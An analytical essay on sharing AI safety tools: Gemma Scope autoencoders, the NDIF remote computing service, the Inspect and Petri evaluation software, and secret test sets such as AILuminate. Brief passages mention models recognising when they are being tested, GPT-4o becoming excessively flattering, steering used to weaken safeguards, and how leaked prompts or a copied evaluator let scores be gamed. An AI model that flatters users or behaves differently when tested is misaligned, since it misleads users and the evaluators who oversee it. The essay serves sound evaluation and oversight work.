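| Models | All layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, a few layers of 27B | All layers of Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270M to 27B |
| Tools | Over 2,000 autoencoders and one set of transcoders | Autoencoders and transcoders, plus some tools that span several layers |
| Chat versions of the models | A few layers of 9B | All five sizes |
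| Parameters in the tools | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Data stored to make them | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |

The licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the tools as long as they credit the source. Google published Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 under its own terms, which users also have to accept.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced what Google believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. The project stored almost five times as much data as the first Gemma Scope, after converting pebibytes to petabytes (a pebibyte is about an eighth larger). For the first set of tools, Google DeepMind used about 15% of the computing that went into training Gemma 2 9B. In the technical paper *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) put this at over 20% of the computing used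 to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

Much of the difficulty in training the autoencoders came from the volume of data. The activations from 8 billion tokens, at one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, fill about 100 tebibytes, and training an autoencoder requires reading them at more than a gibibyte per second to keep the disk from slowing it down. But Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again, and storage let them train many autoencoders on the same activations.

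### One bill and many copies

A university can afford to train a single autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, using 500 million tokens of text. The first Gemma Scope has over 2,000 autoencoders, most of them trained on 8 to 16 times as much text. At the same speed, one processor would need about 22 to 44 years to train them all, which would cost roughly $400,000 to $800,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The estimate is rough because the autoencoders vary in size, but it explains why a group can build its own tool to study one layer but not to follow a feature through a whole model. Lieberum and colleagues gave the cost of a comprehensive suite as a reason why research outside industry had been limited.

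Suppose a suite of interpretability tools costs $500,000 to build, ten well-funded groups would each gain $100,000 from it, and ninety smaller groups would each gain $4,000. No group would build it alone. To recover its costs by selling copies at a single price, a company would have to charge at least $50,000, and only the ten well-funded groups would buy. The total benefit after building costs would be $500,000. If the company gave copies away instead, the total would rise to $860,000, with the whole increase going to the smaller groups. Any price above zero risks excluding a group that the company could serve at almost no cost.

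The company that gives the suite away bears the whole cost, so free release works only if the company has its own reasons to pay. Google DeepMind hoped to make Gemma 2 the best family of models for open interpretability research, and its own researchers used the tools too. Compulsory sharing might have discouraged a company that needed the income, but Google chose to publish the suite and then paid for a second, bigger one.

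### Who has used the tools

According to Google DeepMind, researchers used the first suite to study why models hallucinate, to identify secret knowledge in a model and to train safer models. Other researchers have used the suites mostly to study how models work and to test the tools.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether the labels that language models write for features still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. The work needed a full suite because the analysis covered every layer of Gemma 3 27B and was repeated on the 1B and 12B models, where the main results held. The researchers chose public tools because they wanted to audit what people actually use. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the second suite to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as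 natural gradient flow* (2026) compares other autoencoders with the first suite on 113 classification tasks.

The largest companies had less to gain from the release. OpenAI had already trained autoencoders on GPT-4, and Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet, so they had little use for a set made for smaller models. Outsiders couldn't easily build on that work because both models were closed. The free suites therefore did more for people without big budgets, which isn't true of every free tool. Anyone with a web browser can also look through the features on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts demonstrations of both suites. The tools for the largest model in each family are the hardest to use, because running a 27B model takes much more computing than running the smaller ones.

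### How useful the tools have proved

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the DeepMind team that had built the first suite tested whether autoencoders were useful for recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the sum is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples and doesn't need an autoencoder.

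The autoencoder-based detectors did worse than linear probes, although the team had a decent reason to expect the opposite. A detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental quirks of its training data, and so should cope better with unfamiliar requests. The team trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, some disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. The linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single feature couldn't even fit its training data. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar requests. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder loses relevant information.

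The autoencoders did help in one way, by quickly showing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team cleaned the data before running the comparison. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found this without autoencoders, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods spot poor data about as well. They say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that autoencoder-based detectors do not consistently beat simple ones in difficult conditions.

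After these results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The team still expected autoencoders to help with puzzling failures, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. Linear probes can't do that, because they need examples of what they should detect. In late 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that the team, which Neel Nanda leads, had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems. One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's study of models that can tell when they are being tested, where simple methods of changing a model's activations had worked better than complicated ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's written account, recommends starting with the simplest methods and designing new ones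 only when those fail.

Work from 2026 raises a more basic doubt about whether the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. If ordinary training discovers a model's actual concepts, these versions should score much worse than normal autoencoders. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of precisely editing a model's knowledge. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four leading designs, including the JumpReLU design used in both Gemma Scope suites, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced the activations fairly well.

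The artificial activations had only 100 numbers each, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to Gemma. But nearly all the features the autoencoders found were common. This pattern is worrying for safety work because a model might rarely use the concepts that matter most, such as an intention to deceive.

It is also hard to tell a good autoencoder from a bad one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the field's standard tests five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. One score varied by 23% of its average. Two of the six tests failed so badly that Chanin advises against using them, and at some settings both scored autoencoders lower the longer they had trained. The most reliable test used 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

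Transcoders have had a similar reception. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used the second suite along with transcoders for Llama and Qwen models, and reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, researchers could have learned some of the same things from the original neurons, which come free with the weights.

These findings reduce the benefit we can credit to Gemma Scope, but its open release helped produce some of them. Chanin could measure the noise in the tests on an autoencoder that other researchers can also download and check. If Google had kept the suite to itself, outsiders would have had to rely more on the builders' opinion of it. Finding out what a tool can't do may be one of the main benefits of sharing it when its value is doubtful.

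### Using the tools to improve models

The most varied list of practical uses comes from Qwen, the AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents a free suite of autoencoders for seven Qwen models. The team used several of them to control how a model behaves, a technique called steering. It changes an activation h by adding a feature's direction d, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

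$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive α makes the model express the feature more strongly, and a negative one suppresses it. For example, a Qwen model repeatedly inserted Chinese text into one answer to an English prompt. The team found a highly active feature for Chinese, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. The team then added a penalty during training for activating features of the wrong language. To stop models from repeating themselves endlessly, the team used steering to produce examples of the repetition and trained the model against them.

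Some of the uses are closer to safety. The Qwen team built a classifier for toxic text in several languages and generated new examples for safety training. It also proposed a way to find redundancy in tests, using the features that a question activates as a rough indicator of the skills it needs. For example, a question about the percentage of blue spools of thread needs the same skill as one about the percentage of red socks, so a test may not need both. If a small sample of questions activates nearly all the features that the full test does, the rest probably add little. This could eventually help groups that can't afford to run full evaluations.

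The same suite therefore helps developers build better products and researchers look for dangers. People can also use such methods to weaken a model's safeguards, though anyone who has the weights can already do that for little money.

### The case against publishing

The argument over whether to publish this kind of research is older than Gemma Scope. In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* whether findings might speed up AI capabilities more than safety. They thought a finding could improve models directly or give somebody the idea for an improvement, and a good tool could help developers find and fix weaknesses faster. They also thought usefulness for safety and for capabilities would probably rise together, so the lack of harm so far might only mean that the research wasn't yet useful.

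Publication is hard to undo, and most people who read a machine-learning paper don't work on safety. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggested deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers would publish low-risk work widely, but would first show an insight that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people. Hobbhahn and Chan thought basic discoveries about how networks function were the riskiest to share, and methods for detecting something inside a model were less risky.

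Their evidence included two papers on new model designs whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's interpretability work had been a core motivation. One was *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, or H3, from December 2022, which sought a replacement for attention that needed less computation. Attention is the mechanism most language models use to relate words to one another, and the computation it needs grows with the square of a text's length. Anthropic had described induction heads, parts of a model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "Marie Curie" appears once in a text, an induction head helps the model continue with "Curie" the next time it reaches "Marie". This work helped the H3 researchers see what the designs that used less computation were failing to do.

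H3 shows that published interpretability research can give capability researchers useful ideas. Whether that was harmful depends on whether faster progress is dangerous in itself. A model that reads long documents efficiently benefits most of its users, but someone who fears that powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it would consider the same improvement harmful to everybody.

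Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears that interpretability research could make models more capable. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supported the research but not necessarily doing all of it in public forever. He guessed that the field was still far from insights that would significantly improve models and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he thought that by the time the research was good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would already be producing serious capability improvements, so researchers would have to go private before then. He preferred a network of people in different organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to build stronger models.

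Nanda, one of several researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, replied that a standard of doing no harm is unrealistic for a field that needs many more people. He said researchers should ask whether a result directly helps someone build stronger models without adding to understanding, because trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse them. He also thought that work too harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper, who also contributed an opinion, pointed out that techniques for making models easier to interpret often make them perform worse, which gives developers less reason to use them.

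A commenter on Soares's essay argued that much of interpretability is making tools, not searching for one great secret, and that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small repairs. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

I find this the strongest reply for a tool like Gemma Scope, but it is weaker for a discovery like induction heads, which a reader can use without any software. A private network would also struggle to keep such a discovery secret, since any member can reveal it in conversation.

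By 2025 interpretability had a longer record of improving models than of making them safe. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists H3, better image models and better steering methods among the field's successes, but gives no clear success story for safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of its internals played no part. Qwen's work on mixed languages and repetition is another example of the third route that Hobbhahn and Chan described. So the sceptics were right about the direction of the effect, but the improvements are modest, and Potts regards them as a reason for more interpretability research.

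### Was there a trade-off?

Publishing Gemma Scope almost certainly improved the distribution of benefits without lowering the total. Copies cost almost nothing, and people who couldn't have built a suite themselves gained the most. The release added very little danger. The basic method had been public since 2023, and a company that wanted to use the method on a stronger model would have to train new autoencoders anyway, because each one fits a particular layer of a particular model. None of the studies above used Gemma Scope to make a model more capable.

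This conclusion depends partly on the tools' limits. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that usefulness for safety and for capabilities rise together, a tool that let anyone read a model's reasoning accurately would be far more useful and also riskier to publish. One of the researchers they consulted thought that proper safety work would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that is roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Someone with that understanding could probably build much better models too. Gemma Scope is nowhere near that level, so we can learn little from its record about how to handle a tool that reaches it.

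It is less clear whether Google should have built the suites. The computing power and engineers' time might have done more for safety elsewhere, and linear probes need far less of both. A free suite may also have drawn researchers towards a method that the suites' builders now think the field has overvalued. But these are objections to building the suites and choosing this method. Once the tools existed, keeping them private would have saved almost nothing.

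Users do depend on Google for the next suite. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026, with the largest version at 31 billion parameters according to Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*, but the two suites cover only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Researchers can keep their copies forever, but can use them only to study older models. Qwen's suite helps by giving them a second source, though a company chose which models it covers too. A public fund for training autoencoders on models that researchers pick would give them more say, but results since 2025 suggest the money should first go to finding out which tools work.

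## Shared computers for studying large models: NDIF

Gemma Scope is free, but many researchers lack the hardware to run the larger Gemma models, and the biggest open-weight models need far more of it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs several large models on shared machines in the United States and lets researchers experiment on their inner workings over the internet for free. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops it with a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Unlike downloads, computing time is limited, so someone has to decide who gets it.

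### The models researchers could afford to study

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) measured how far interpretability research lagged behind the best models by recording the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers. It compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, researchers still studied models that scored below 40%, although much better ones were available to download. Hardware was part of the reason, since a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory.

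Those papers come from a 2024 review, so the figure is out of date, though the NDIF team still relied on the survey in a 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) covers a neighbouring field. It examines 18,574 papers in which academics evaluate AI models, and compares each paper's main model with the best one available at the time. On a general index of capability, the gap grew from 7.64 points in April 2023 to 22.46 in April 2026. Many of those academics could have used newer models through an API, so hardware probably explains less of their lag.

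Researchers who can study only small models may not lose much if those models work like large ones. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) cites evidence that circuits, groups of parts that together perform a task, develop along similar paths in models of different sizes. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models and found that attention design mattered more than parameter count. In models with grouped-query attention, a design that makes models cheaper to run, each circuit sat in one or two places and was easy to disable. Circuits were spread out and hard to remove in models with the older multi-head design.

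This helps a researcher with a single processor, who can choose a small model of recent design. It is less helpful for the many experiments on GPT-2, which has the older design. Researchers also cannot use a small model to study abilities that appear only in the largest ones.

### How many experiments share one model

Most interpretability experiments insert a little code between the model's steps. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then completes the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". On a private machine, the researcher first has to load all 8 billion parameters. With NNsight, the team's free software library, the researcher writes three lines and adds an instruction to run them remotely.

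NNsight turns those lines into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the connections between them. If V is the set of values in the model's own computation and A the set of its operations, the experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′. Connections called getters carry values from the model to the experiment, and setters carry the experiment's values back:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

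In the example, a setter writes the 10s into the three neurons and a getter reads the model's answer. An edit can't depend on a value that results from that edit, because the graph would then contain a cycle.

NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. The server adds the graph's operations to a run of the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. The model stays in memory between requests, so different researchers can take turns using it. Each edit lasts for one run, and users work with a copy of the parameters, so one person's edits don't change anybody else's results. According to NNsight's guide, more recent versions skip the graph and run the researcher's code directly, pausing it until the model produces each value.

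On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher gets exclusive use of a machine and has to load the model onto it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that loading Llama 3.1 8B took 6 seconds, while the experiment itself took a third of a second. The experiment used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Loading time rises almost in proportion to a model's size, whereas NDIF adds a roughly constant communication delay. Running experiments remotely on NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

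### What sharing saves and when the queue begins

Suppose a machine that can hold a large model costs $16 an hour, and a researcher runs 200 experiments of about 10 seconds each in an eight-hour day. The researcher pays $128 for the day, but the experiments take only about 33 minutes. The machine is idle the rest of the time, while the researcher writes code and reads results.

If several people share the machine, they can divide the bill, but their requests sometimes collide. When requests arrive at random and vary in length, queueing theory gives the average wait as

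$$W = \frac{s\,\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where s is the average length of a request and ρ is the fraction of the day the machine is busy.

| Users | Daily cost per user | Machine busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $128.00 | 7% | under 1 second |
| 5 | $25.60 | 35% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | $12.80 | 69% | 23 seconds |
| 14 | $9.14 | 97% | about 6 minutes |

Going from one user to ten saves each person $115 a day, with a wait of 23 seconds. Going from ten to fourteen saves less than $4 more and makes the wait 15 times longer. A researcher who waits for each answer could then no longer finish 200 experiments in a day. With a fifteenth user, more work arrives than the machine can finish. Researchers can reduce the waiting by bundling several experiments into one request, which NNsight allows, so that they queue only once.

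The European Deep Inference Fabric (eDIF), a pilot version of NDIF at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, ran a trial from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) report in *eDIF* that three models filled its eight processors. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took five, an 8-billion-parameter one took two, and GPT-2 took the last. GPT-2 needed at most half a gigabyte but occupied a 48-gigabyte processor because the system couldn't put two models on one. On the busiest day, users sent just over 700 requests. If each took 10 seconds, that would be about two hours of work, so eDIF was probably shorter of room for models than of time to run experiments.

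NDIF has more capacity. In 2026 it was using eight Nvidia H200 processors and 24 older A40s at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. It lists the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which apparently means the server loads them on request. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows smaller models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

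This is a big improvement on what most university groups can run, but Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and R1 from January 2025. Kimi K3, from July 2026, would need about 2,800 gigabytes of memory even at reduced precision, and NDIF's listed processors have roughly 2,300 in total. NDIF also can't host closed frontier models.

### Who gets a place

Anyone in the world can install NNsight and run it on their own hardware, but NDIF's hosted computing is for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The sign-up instructions in NDIF's *Get Started* are looser and describe the models as "open for public use". The guide to lmprobe, an independent tool that connects to NDIF, warns of US-only access in *Remote Execution*. The restriction reflects NDIF's funding, since NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* presents NDIF as a service for US researchers. Users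 also need permission from a model's owner, which they get through Hugging Face. Each request then joins the queue for its model.

By mid-2026, NDIF counted more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. Some researchers ran NNsight on their own machines, so the count doesn't show how many papers depended on NDIF's shared computers. To reach people without engineering support, NDIF offers a browser tool that needs no programming, and it is building its user community with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges.

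The team at eDIF chose its users individually. It received 29 applications and accepted 16 researchers from seven countries, all in western or southern Europe. Applicants needed a European affiliation, expertise in interpretability and a project that required a lot of computing and would fit on the machines. The accepted researchers shared a first-come, first-served queue. Those who gave feedback were pleased with it, and about half of them estimated that it saved them 10% to 30% of their time. But few users gave feedback, and the reported percentages are consistent with six respondents.

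The 16 researchers were selected for their need for heavy computing, but they mostly used GPT-2 and the 8B model, which fit on one or two processors, and only occasionally used the 70B model. This only weakly supports choosing users by expertise, because a student with a laptop could have used the same small models well. The Ansbach server stayed open to selected pilot users afterwards, and the team planned to introduce quotas or reserved time slots.

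Misuse is a smaller concern with NDIF than with a hacking model. The NDIF team presents hosting as a middle ground between closed models and open weights, because users can examine and alter a model without having its weights. Hosting adds little protection for models that anyone can already download. Free computing might help an attacker who can't afford processors, but NDIF can at least withdraw a user's access.

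### Free tools on a laptop

A 2025 essay from Brookings, a US think tank, cites a study of members of Zindi, an African network of data scientists. The study found that only 1% had graphics processors (the chips that run large models) on their own premises. Another 4% paid for cloud access, and most of these could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight usage limits.

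According to the essay, $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an old Nvidia A100 processor, or roughly $17 an hour. That is far above the $2 an hour that the last section assumed for one A100, so the figure may describe a machine with eight of them. The 4% may therefore have more computing power than the essay suggests. The other 95% still have too little, which limits how far any free download can spread its benefits. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, more than an ordinary laptop has. Most Zindi members could look at Gemma Scope's features in a web browser, but they couldn't run their own experiments on the larger models.

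A remote service requires much less of its users. With NNsight, a researcher can test an experiment on a laptop using a small model, then send the same code to a large one. Researchers can also submit a request and collect the result later, which helps where the power often fails. Sub-Saharan African countries average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. Downloads are a bigger obstacle, since some at eDIF took half an hour. But a researcher can often do the calculation on the server and download only the answer.

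A service like NDIF would help people in the 95% most, but NDIF requires an American connection and eDIF required a European one. Brookings suggests that African researchers pool their resources through their own networks. At $2 per processor-hour, an eight-processor machine running day and night costs about $11,500 a month, which twelve of the researchers who already spend $1,000 could cover together. It would be idle much of the time, and other people could use those hours at almost no cost to the twelve.

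### When rationing forces a choice

While a machine has time to spare, admitting the people with the least access delays the most productive users by a few seconds per request. Turning away a Kenyan student when the processors are idle therefore lowers the total benefit and spreads it less evenly. NSF has good reason to put the researchers it funds first, but it could do so by ranking requests. If foreign users' jobs ran only when nobody in the US was waiting, an American user would wait at most for one short job to finish. Supporting the extra users would still take staff time.

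When demand exceeds a server's capacity, some requests have to wait or go unmet. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a day. Three expert teams want 300 each and thirty newcomers want 10 each, so demand is 1,200. If gains have the same diminishing returns as in the earlier example with 21 units of computing, a newcomer's tenth request is worth more than an expert team's 300th unless the experts get about 5.5 times as much from the same number of requests. Limiting each expert team to 233 would then raise the total benefit and spread it more evenly. The National Research Platform (NRP), which provides language models to US researchers, uses a simple version of such a limit. Its fair use policy allows one user two simultaneous requests to a Kimi model and 16 to the smaller gpt-oss, with exceptions by arrangement.

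Experts may well be 5.5 times as productive, but publication records are a poor measure of this. Hao, Huang and colleagues reviewed 6,517 papers for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) and found that papers with more computing tended to get more citations. An operator who ranks applicants by citations will therefore partly reward them for the computing they already had.

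Limits on each user don't help with jobs that are useful only when finished, such as training an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 405B, which could tie up NDIF's best processors for days. Memory is also limited. At eDIF, the 70B model took up five of the eight processors but was used only occasionally, and those five could have held two more 8B models. Participants had asked for small Qwen and Gemma models. Keeping the 70B model served a few experts who might not have been able to run it elsewhere, while replacing it would have served more people, including those with only a laptop.

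If the operator loaded the big model on fixed days, or on demand as NDIF seems to do, both groups could use the processors at different times. But when a job needs the whole machine for a week, the operator has to pick one team, because splitting the time equally would leave every team with an unfinished job.

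## Public and secret test questions

A test becomes less accurate once developers have seen its questions, unlike a shared computer, which is as useful to the next researcher as it was to the last. Sharing the software that runs the test doesn't make the test less accurate, so the owner can give away the software and keep the questions secret.

### Free software: Inspect and Petri

UK AISI's *Inspect* describes a free framework for testing language models, which has three parts. A dataset is usually a table with one column for inputs and another for the right answers or marking guidance. In one sample question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry while Noah is out of the room, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. Solvers turn the input into a response. The simplest one passes the input to the model and collects the output, while others let the model use tools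 or criticise its own draft. Scorers mark the result, sometimes with another model's help. To test something else, a user replaces the table and keeps the rest.

UK AISI published Inspect, its testing software, in May 2024 without giving away its secret questions. The licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the software. More than 240 people have contributed code, according to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, an independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect.

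Inspect has been downloaded 115.5 million times, including 3.7 million in the most recent 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* count. The count includes downloads by automated systems, which may fetch a new copy every time a programmer changes a line of code, so the number of people must be far smaller. The adoption by Apollo and METR is better evidence, since both could have built something else.

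A team that uses Inspect still needs a safe place to run code that a model has written, a way to track its requests to AI companies, and computers to host open-weight models. UK AISI found that every team attempting serious evaluation was building these from scratch, so it published its own designs too.

Anthropic's Petri tests how a model behaves over a long conversation. The user supplies a seed, a short description of a situation that might tempt the model to misbehave. An "auditor" model then acts out the situation, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other faults. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the tool with 111 seeds and results for 14 frontier models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Testing one model with two auditors produced 362 conversations, and three judges scored each one.

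Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose tools also include Inspect, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. A company that writes the test for its own product has a conflict of interest, and the handover reduces that conflict without disadvantaging the tool's users.

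Petri's seeds are public, so developers could train their models on them. Publishing seeds does less damage than publishing ordinary test questions, because the auditor improvises and the model faces a somewhat different conversation each time. Anyone still worried can write private seeds and run them with the same software.

A model can also recognise a test it has never seen, for instance because the imaginary customer behaves oddly. Anthropic rewrote the old seeds and added a filter that rejects unrealistic messages from the auditor. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. In the more realistic scenarios, however, some models overlooked the opportunity to misbehave.

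### What exposure does to a score

Suppose a model would fail 10% of the questions on a safety test if it had never seen any of them, but it has learned good answers to 30% of them in advance. It passes those and fails a tenth of the other 70%, so it appears to fail 7%. If f is the true failure rate and e is the share of questions the model has learned, then

$$f_{observed} = f(1 - e)$$

A rival model that has seen nothing and fails 8% is safer, but looks worse.

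The formula assumes that the model learned a random 30% of the questions. A developer who fixes the model's failures one at a time will lower the observed rate much further. If the learned questions include every one that the model used to fail, the observed rate is zero. The formula also assumes that the model learned only those answers. Sometimes a model learns a more general lesson from practice questions, and then f itself falls, which is what a safety team wants. The only way to tell whether this has happened is to test the model on questions it hasn't practised.

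An owner who has kept some questions secret can estimate how much a model has learned. If the model fails 10% of the secret questions and 7% of equally hard public ones, e is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. But in a short test, a gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Each set would need about 700 questions for the gap to be twice its standard error, a measure of how much the result varies by chance.

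In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of questions from MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. The model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, but never did so for questions published after its release. High scores on MATH-500 were therefore poor evidence that the model could reason.

A developer can also gain from seeing questions similar to those on the test. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of the site's data. Raising the share of this data in training from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a test built from similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but didn't improve its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU. They estimated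 that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Most of the benefit therefore probably went to the companies that were already ahead.

### AILuminate: practice papers and a sealed exam

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and universities. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts, which MLCommons drew at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons uses the other for official grades. The prompts are written as if by imaginary users, half of whom ask for harmful material directly. The others know a little about safeguards and try an excuse,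 such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

MLCommons also keeps the official evaluator secret. This is a group of AI models that decide together whether each answer is acceptable. A developer who had a copy could use it as a filter, blocking exactly the answers it would mark down, and get a perfect score with a chatbot that wasn't perfectly safe. MLCommons' *Technical Users* offers four versions of the test:

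| Version | Prompts | Evaluator | Who can run it | Publishable as an AILuminate grade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open model, such as Meta's Llama Guard | Anyone | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open model | Anyone who gets the prompts from MLCommons | No |
| Online practice | Large practice set | Secret official evaluator | Developers, through MLCommons' service | No |
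| Official | 12,000 secret prompts | Secret official evaluator | Developers, by arrangement with MLCommons | Yes |

A chatbot is graded Excellent if it gives unacceptable answers to at most 0.1% of prompts. The other grades compare its failure rate with a reference score based on the two best small open models. A chatbot is Good if its failure rate is between half and one and a half times the reference, and Fair if it is between one and a half and three times. If the reference fails 6% of prompts and a chatbot truly fails 10%, the chatbot is Fair. If it has learned 30% of the prompts in advance, it appears to fail 7% and is graded Good, and a buyer who looks only at the grade can't tell the difference.

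The official test risks exposing the secret prompts. The chatbot has to be available through an API or a hosting service, so the prompts go to computers that the developer or its host controls. MLCommons has now tested 109 models. It keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set, and it can permanently ban developers who break its rules, for instance by tuning a chatbot to refuse whole topics just because they are on the test. These measures are sensible, but rotation only limits the damage from a leak and doesn't help identify who was responsible.

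In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners tried a more technical solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that outside testing previously meant handing over either the questions or the model. The partners ran unreleased AILuminate prompts from MLCommons on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The test took place inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. Both sides first approved the code. The hardware then proved that it was running that code, and the encrypted prompts and weights went in only after this. Only AVERI, the non-profit that ran this test, could decrypt the results, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Singapore's AI safety institute did the same with its own prompts.

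The pilot ran on Google's own cloud service, so the testers had to trust the hardware's proof and the security of the enclave. The pilot also took a lot of specialised work. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes nearly a decade of work on the software, including a 2024 trial between Anthropic and AISI that used only public material. Later tests should cost less because the system already exists, but for now a company with three employees is more likely to use the ordinary online service.

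### What small developers and other languages get

A small developer can immediately download AILuminate's free demo of 1,200 prompts and use it to detect a serious problem. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time would give about 12 bad answers. But a chatbot that gives no bad answers could still have a true failure rate of around 0.25%, so the demo can't establish that it deserves an Excellent grade. The full practice set has ten times as many prompts and gives a much more precise estimate.

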